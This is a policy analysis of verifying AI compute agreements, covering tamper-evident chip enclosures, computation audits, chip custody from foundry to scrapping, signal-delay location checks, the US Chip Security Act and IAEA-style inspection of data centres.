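Even if every enclosure is sound, inspectors know only that nobody has opened one. They depend on the guarantee processor and its software to learn what the accelerators computed. That software can have flaws even when the enclosure is intact, as the attacks on the IBM 4758's banking software showed.

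A seal also does not show whether someone has copied a model. Copying leaves the original unchanged, whereas removing plutonium from a container leaves less behind, which a new measurement can reveal. Ansari notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice. A flexHEG device could encrypt a model before it left the enclosure so that only approved devices could use it, but this would not help with copies made before the device was installed.

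Inspectors can remeasure nuclear material but not past computation, so the nearest substitute is to re-run part of the computation from records. Petrie and Aarne adopt a method from the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which the device takes snapshots of its memory at random moments and stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each in secure hardware. At an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that supposedly led from one to the next. The auditor checks the snapshots against the hashes and can re-run selected stretches to see whether they give the recorded result. Ansari's account of the proposal says the two sides could do this on a neutral cluster that both trust.

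Re-running is weaker than measuring again in one respect, because an auditor can re-run only logged computations, whereas a radiation detector examines the material itself regardless of the records. The log must therefore cover everything the accelerators did, and its completeness depends on the same hardware that the seal protects. An audit may also expose commercial or military secrets and take skilled engineers a long time. Ansari judges the existing methods immature and not yet provably secure.

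Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations across a cluster is closer to a custody record. Each device would keep a log of the work done by every accelerator that could have contributed to its data, and would attach the log to any data it sent on. The log would list each contributor separately, because a single running total would count some work twice when data returned to a device that had already handled it.

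The scheme's weak point is data from outside the cluster, because a developer could disguise a half-trained model as ordinary input and restart the count of operations. An auditor would have to either explain such data or confirm that it had existed for a set period. If that period were three months and each run were limited to 10^26 operations, a developer working in stages would need more than two years to reach 10^27.

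### Tamper evidence as the standard

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim for tamper evidence comparable to the IAEA's, not perfect resistance to tampering. Against companies and well-resourced groups outside government, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. States can afford laboratories that alter or probe individual chips, so against them the aim is for an attack to leave signs that inspectors could find by examining devices, cutting some open or comparing them with a register of chips.

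This goal is more attainable than the one Petrie and colleagues set for flexHEG, whose enclosures were meant to withstand even highly motivated states. They conceded that early versions might have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne wrote that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and that the cost per device of doing so is hard to estimate.

Ansari assumes that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, but gives no figure. The Los Alamos seal tests are a reason for caution, since repeating an attack cost a tiny fraction of the first attempt. Chips are far harder to attack than seals, but for both, the cost of the first successful attack is a poor guide to the cost of the thousandth. Testers could reduce the uncertainty by attacking a series of identical enclosures and recording how quickly the cost fell.

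Ansari considers supply-chain attacks by states more serious. A state could insert a hidden weakness during design, manufacture or packaging and affect an entire production run without opening any finished devices. If an enclosure were fitted afterwards, its seal would be intact at every inspection even though the chips inside were already compromised.

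## Tracking AI chips from the factory to an inspected data centre

Custody records would have to follow a chip from the factory to its destruction to cover the part of its life that an enclosure misses. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the allegations, but got no figure. The total number of diverted chips is still unknown, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers it the most important thing for the hearings to establish.

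### From the foundry to the buyer

An accelerator starts as a die, a small rectangle of circuitry that a foundry makes on a silicon wafer alongside many others. While testing the wafer, the foundry can burn a permanent number into each die by blowing tiny fuses. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip. A forger could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a number of their choice would require opening the chip and doing difficult laboratory work.

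TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, almost certainly keeps a database of these numbers, though Cankaya infers this from industry practice. An employee working with smugglers could alter the database, so Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the whole thing. TSMC would hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. Any later change to an entry would produce a different final hash. To prove that a chip was in the database, TSMC would have to reveal that chip's entry and one hash from each level, about 24 hashes for ten million chips. The other entries would stay private.

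This protects the list against later changes but not against omissions at the start. Foundries discard faulty dies, so someone could record a working die as faulty and take it without it ever being counted as a chip. Inspectors would have to check that the good dies and the destroyed faulty ones add up to the number of dies on the wafers that entered production.

A packaging plant then joins the die to its memory and, in some designs, to a second die. The finished package has its own serial number. An inspector in a data centre can trace that number back to the foundry's list only if the plant recorded which dies went into which package.

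Next, computer makers build the packages into servers, and custody passes to companies that the chip's designer does not control. Each company has its own parts lists and invoices, but these do not form a single record. Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which every company signs the chip's number when it hands the chip on. If a chip went missing, the last signature would show who had held it. But a signature cannot show that the chip was in the box, so somebody still has to open a sample of boxes and read the chips' numbers.

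For the sale itself, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global chip registry and requiring sellers to identify their customers. Megaspeed's history shows how difficult such checks can be. By McGuire's account, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, a newly formed Singapore entity took over the company in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked AI chip sales to businesses headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and very little money. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. A shared registry could have warned those suppliers in 2025, but it would have helped less in 2023, when Megaspeed was an eligible buyer on paper.

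Other diversions happen in transit. In December 2025 US authorities shut down a network that, Cankaya writes, had used shell companies and false shipping documents to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators to China. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments. A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it follows the box or server it is hidden in, and smugglers may remove the chips.

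### Installation, repair and scrapping

Once the servers are running, the main record is the owner's inventory. An inspector could compare it with the registry and count the machines, but the count is reliable only if the labels are accurate. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a US case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and moved labels to get around export rules. An inspector who relied on the labels could have counted accelerators that were somewhere else. Reading the number in the die, or having the chip sign a random message with its own key, would be a much better test.

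Chips regularly leave a data centre for legitimate repairs. If 5 per cent of the accelerators in a 100,000-chip data centre failed each year, 5,000 would leave for repair or disposal, and the owner could add a few hundred working chips without making the total look unusual. The remedy is to record the serial numbers of both the old and new chips at every replacement, and to test some of the chips that the owner has declared faulty. Someone other than the owner would also have to witness the destruction of scrapped chips, because otherwise the owner could sell chips and record them as scrapped.

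Chips are in one way easier to account for than nuclear material. Measurements of plutonium always contain some error, so inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. Chips can be counted exactly, so the number made should equal the total in place, in transit and destroyed, and any missing chip has an identifier and a last known holder.

### Checking location by signal delay

Between visits, a regulator could check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal can outrun light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

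distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. If the owner could use radio for the whole route, the signal would travel at nearly 300,000 km per second and the limit would be 1,500 km. Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

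The method therefore works best for showing that a chip is near a permitted place. If a server in Singapore received a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be in mainland China. If the server were 100 km from a border, the answer would have to arrive within one millisecond to show that the chip was on the right side, so a regulator would need servers close to the data centres it wanted to check. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites the former engineer Tim Fist, who expects the method to identify the country a chip is in.

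*Location Verification for AI Chips* rates delay measurement as the most promising approach and estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The paper recommends combining delay measurement with a registry of chips. Without one, a regulator would not notice a smuggled chip that never goes online and so gives no location.

The check locates only the chip's signing key. If an owner extracted the key, a cheap device in Singapore could use it to answer the check while the chip itself ran in another country. The forged attestations described earlier make this risk more than theoretical.

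A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer in China can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet. McGuire reports that US rules issued on 16 November 2026 prohibited China from renting large quantities of the chips it was not allowed to buy, and required licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Enforcing the rental ban will require records of customers as well as chips.

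### American law and Nvidia's software in late 2026

The main US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Its first version required location verification within 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March 2026, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42–0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that by 18 November the bill was part of negotiations over the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December.

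*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The idea has moved well beyond hardware, since the requirement could be met by on-site audits, signal-delay checks, or periodic statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. An American company making such a statement would also have to control the chips' repair and disposal, the two ways chips leave a data centre that an ordinary inventory tracks worst. The department would be allowed but not required to keep a registry of each chip's location and user.

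Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random and would give smugglers time to move things. The objection is sound, since occasional inspections deter smugglers largely through surprise. The bill also became weaker on tampering. The March version required companies to report signs of it, while the June version only allows Commerce to demand such reports.

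Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require off-switches, or location checks that need changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips in the United States. It is therefore a tool for export control, and a rival state would learn nothing from it about American data centres. Within two years, however, Commerce would have to report what it would cost to tamper with chips on a large scale. That figure could help the designers of sealed enclosures, since neither side of the argument over enclosures has it.

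In May 2025, Huang was still saying there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Nvidia later demonstrated its own optional software, which uses attestation data and network delay to estimate which country a chip is in, Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported. A related service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia presents it mainly as a way for owners to monitor their machines. The owner installs the service, which keeps an inventory and checks daily that each chip's configuration is genuine.

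Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that smugglers don't have to opt in to the service. The signed checks also work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 chips in the December 2025 smuggling case belong to the older Hopper generation, which the service can monitor but not attest.

The feasibility of such tracking is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements, and that Nvidia did not respond to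 requests for comment. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already run on the H100. Together, these accounts make it hard to believe that estimating the country where a cooperative owner keeps its chips is infeasible, but they provide no evidence about whether tracking would work against an owner with the time and money to extract keys.

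### Guarding the building

States that distrust each other can shift some of the verification from the chip to the building. A large data centre has a few gates and a limited number of outside cables, which are easier to watch than 100,000 enclosures. Guards acceptable to both sides could check every server against the registry at the gate, much as the inspectors in the 2009 warhead exercise checked containers. Inspectors could walk the halls at short notice and compare the cabling with the plans. Monitors on the network links could record or limit how much data passed.

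Limiting the data that accelerators can exchange can restrict what they do together. Suppose inspectors divided a data centre into two halls and capped the link between them at one gigabit per second. Sending a terabyte of model updates from one hall to the other would take more than two hours, whereas accelerators in an ordinary large training run exchange updates every few seconds. The cap would make it impractical to train one model across both halls in the usual way. Some training methods exchange updates much less often, so inspectors would have to account for them when setting the cap and lower it as the methods improved.

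Seals would still be useful on cable ducts, unused network ports and stored spares, but only alongside other safeguards. An intruder who could defeat the seal on a duct would also have to get past the guards, and any new cable would have to go unnoticed at the next inspection of the hall. Constant guarding also reduces the owner's unsupervised access.

Permanent guarding is expensive, though. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time guards, not counting leave. IAEA inspectors average about ten days a year at each location. Permanent guarding is realistic only if the accelerators that matter are concentrated in a modest number of large sites. It also doesn't show what the chips are computing, since guards see only equipment and monitoring an encrypted link reveals only the volume of traffic. Hosts would also worry that the monitors were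 spying.

### Undeclared chips and the right to look for them

All of this applies to data centres that inspectors know about and may enter. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and compared them with possible AI counterparts. She considered whether each counterpart was technically possible, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

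The IAEA requires every facility to submit an itemised list of its nuclear material. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand it. She rates a public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping information as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. For inventories, counting the hardware is easier than establishing an international body with the power to demand them. A government could require them within its own borders, or make them a condition of export, well before any treaty.

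Inspectors also need a legal right to enter. According to the IAEA, 191 states had nuclear safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. AI has no comparable treaty, and an American statute cannot by itself give American officials the right to enter a building in Malaysia. Audits under the Chip Security Act would depend on what the buyer had agreed to and what the host government allowed.

Inspectors with a right of entry can still look in the wrong place. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it accounted for. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the site they had been inspecting. Even flawless seals on the declared material would not have revealed the programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and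 wider access so that they could look for what states had not declared.

A secret data centre might be easier to supply than Iraq's programme was, because companies sold many accelerators before anyone proposed a registry. If ten million were already in use and owners registered 99 per cent of them, the remaining 100,000 could fill a large data centre. Old production records would be most valuable here, because inspectors could compare them with the registry to find out how many chips were missing and which ones. The records would have to cover every foundry, including those in China, and the customer names in them might be false. McGuire notes that the November rules also target Chinese shell companies that have AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

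Accelerators wear out and newer ones surpass them, whereas plutonium from the 1980s is still usable in a weapon. If every new chip were entered in a registry when it was made, the unregistered stock would therefore matter a little less each year, provided that smugglers were not adding to it.
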